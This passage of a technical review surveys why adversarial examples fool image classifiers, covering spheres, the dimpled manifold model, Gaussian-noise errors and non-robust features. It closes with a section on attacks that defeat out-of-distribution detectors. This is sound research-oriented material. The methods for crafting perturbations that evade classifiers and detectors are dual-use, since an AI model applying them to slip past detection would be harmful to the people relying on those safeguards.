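These adversarial examples are still on the data manifold, and every point on the inner sphere has the same density, so a density test couldn't distinguish them from the points they came from. This is a counterexample to the general claim that misclassified points near the data must be improbable, but it doesn't show how common such points are in photographs.

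High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point serves as the pole. A region that covers even 1% of the surface must therefore reach almost to the equator and come close to most other points. For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

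Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and in 500 dimensions the bound is about 0.10. It holds for every classifier, however it makes its errors.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on this dataset, there is no hope of finding a characteristic that identifies an example as tampered with. That is too strong if it covers all possible detectors, because measuring a point's distance from the centre and comparing it with the classifier's label would expose every error. But this check solves the original classification problem, so it is another detector that requires the right answer.

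Close errors aren't inevitable even here. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 coefficients that shape its boundary were wrong, and adversarial examples existed.

### How far the spheres resemble real images

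Unlike a sphere, which is the same in every direction, MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the difference with half-spaces, regions on one side of a flat boundary. They imagined a classifier that misclassifies everything in a half-space and measured the average distance from MNIST images to that half-space.

| Where the errors lie | Share of natural images | Mean L2 distance to an error |
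|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space along a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of an adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The distances for the two networks were measured with attacks, which may miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be smaller. The half-spaces work like the two directions in the Gaussian example. Errors along a low-variance direction can be a hundred times rarer than errors along the direction of greatest variance and still be nearly eighty times closer to a typical image.

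The table also shows that the shape of MNIST doesn't force errors to be close. A classifier could have 1% error with its errors at an average distance of 6.59. The adversarially trained network had twice the ordinary network's error rate, but its errors were almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that the theorem doesn't carry over directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the geometry of spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension.

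Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for errors on the manifold of more realistic images. They trained a generative model for each class to turn a short code into an image, and attacked the code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code might remove the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They found misclassified images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

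Stutz and colleagues regard these images as ordinary generalisation errors that a large enough test set would reveal. Training on them improved accuracy on natural images. The experiment suggests that some misclassified images near natural ones are on the manifold, but this conclusion depends on how well the generative models imitate the real classes. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generated images don't strictly belong to the true manifold. The generated images also usually differ more from the originals in pixel space than ordinary adversarial examples do, so an attacker who wants the smallest distortion would rarely produce them.

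### Leaving the manifold at a right angle

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for the detectors' premise. Stutz and colleagues generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating them, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked the pixels and then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

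They obtained the same result on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. But nearly any change to an image would give this result, because a random change to 784 pixels has on average about √(50/784), or 25%, of its length inside a 50-dimensional space and 97% at right angles to it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, base an account of training on this right angle. They argue that a network's decision boundary first moves very close to the whole image manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In the simplest version, the manifold is a horizontal sheet, and the boundary is a second sheet that dips just below the cat images and rises just above the dog images. Moving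 a cat image a tiny distance straight down can then make the network classify it as a dog, although there are no real dog images there.

This account resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but it covers curved boundaries and predicts how they develop during training. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then levelled off, as the account predicts. The account also explains why adversarial changes are small and look like noise rather than the target class.

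To test the account on real images, they used an autoencoder to approximate the manifold and compared three versions of PGD: one that could change the image freely, one restricted to changes at right angles to the manifold, and one restricted to changes along it. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion was about 0.30 for the unrestricted attack, 0.305 for the right-angle attack, and 1.87 for the attack along the manifold. The changes along the manifold also made more visual sense, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird.

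Much of the gap comes from the number of directions available to each attack, so it is less decisive than it looks. Suppose that a classifier is linear and its gradient points in a random direction, unrelated to the manifold. If the manifold has k of the n dimensions, an attack along it needs about √(n/k) times the distortion of an unconstrained attack, and an attack at right angles to it needs about √(n/(n − k)) times as much. The table compares these predictions with the measurements.

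| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Along the manifold, measured | Along the manifold, random gradient | At right angles, measured | At right angles, random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |

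Only the CIFAR-10 classifier was harder to fool with changes along the manifold than it would be if its gradient pointed in a random direction. Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison for the angle of ordinary adversarial changes, and again CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the changes pointed off the manifold more than random directions do. Their experiments show that adversarial images leave the approximate manifold mainly because most directions lead off it, so random noise leaves it too.

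The natural images were already off that surface. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction by the autoencoder was 7.88, about 26 times the length of the adversarial change (0.30). The paper also reports a mean squared error that implies a distance of only about 0.55, so one of the figures must be wrong or use a different scale, but even 0.55 is larger than the adversarial change. A detector that measured distance from this surface would have to find a small change among much larger natural deviations.

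### Errors under random noise

If adversarial images occupied strange pockets of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues proposed, random noise should tell us little about where they are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that it is a good guide. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image and measured the share μ of noisy versions that the classifier got wrong. For a linear classifier, this determines the distance d to the nearest error:

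d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and d is about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away from the original. A 1% error rate among images at that distance therefore implies an adversarial example more than twenty times closer.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the formula came close for most test images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For one ImageNet photograph, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues also plotted a flat slice through image space containing the photograph, an error found with random noise, and the PGD error. Both errors lay in the same connected region, and the only difference in the slice was that the PGD error was closer to the photograph.

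A density test based on the noise would rate the adversarial image as more ordinary than a typical noisy one. In the example with σ = 0.1, the log-density is highest at the unaltered image. It is only 2.7 lower at the nearest error, compared with about 1,536 lower at a typical noisy version.

Ford and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial images are a special kind of error that only an attack can produce. It is weaker evidence against the claim that these images are off the natural distribution, because *PixelDefend* had shown that images with this much noise are off it too. A detector could still reject both kinds of image if it could measure how far they are from the natural distribution, but it would also reject many noisy photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

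### Changes that copy real features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial changes imitate patterns that really do help to classify natural images. Shamir and colleagues describe their main experiment in a simplified form with two classes:

1. Train a network on natural images of both classes.
2. Alter each training image so that this network assigns it to the other class.
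3. Train a new network only on the altered images, using the wrong labels.
4. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In step 3, every picture that looks like a cat is labeled as the other class. Yet in step 4, the new network labels many of the real cats as cats. The adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the class they imitate. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, which predict the class but can be reversed by a small change.

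Shamir and colleagues offer a different explanation. The attack in step 2 moves all the cat images to one side of the manifold and all the other images to the opposite side. The new network fits its boundary to this shifted surface and ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first. They consider the two explanations compatible, with directions off the manifold serving as the non-robust features.

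An attack is harder to detect when the feature it imitates takes ordinary values. Suppose that a faint texture has a strength of about +0.01 in photographs of cats and −0.01 in photographs of dogs. An attack lowers a cat's texture by 0.02, so that it matches a dog's. The texture and the shape in the altered image are each common among natural images, and only their combination is unusual. To notice it, a detector must recognise the shape as a cat's even though the texture is a dog's, and a classifier that could do this reliably would not have mistaken the cat for a dog.

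### Attacks on out-of-distribution scores

If the scores of out-of-distribution detectors measured distance from the data distribution reliably, a barely visible change to an image should hardly affect them.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* showed that small targeted changes can make detectors accept images from a foreign dataset or reject images from their own. These changes defeated several detection scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and one based on CLIP. Azizmalayeri, Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, then re-tested detectors designed to withstand such attacks. With changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, almost all did worse than random guessing.

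A slightly altered house number is still a house number, so an ordinary score can't prove that an image belongs to the distribution. For the same reason, the finding that 80% of C&W images on CIFAR-10 had a higher feature density than their originals shows that the density score was a poor detector, but not that the images were more natural.

Diffusion models haven't removed this difficulty, because an attacker can use one too. Zhou and colleagues noted this about the expected perturbation score. The older view of adversarial images also persists. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) calls them perhaps the most extreme form of distribution shift, although its experiments use natural shifts, such as drawings and other stylised versions of ImageNet objects. Even these plainly different images often produced activity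 patterns inside the network close to those of ordinary photographs.
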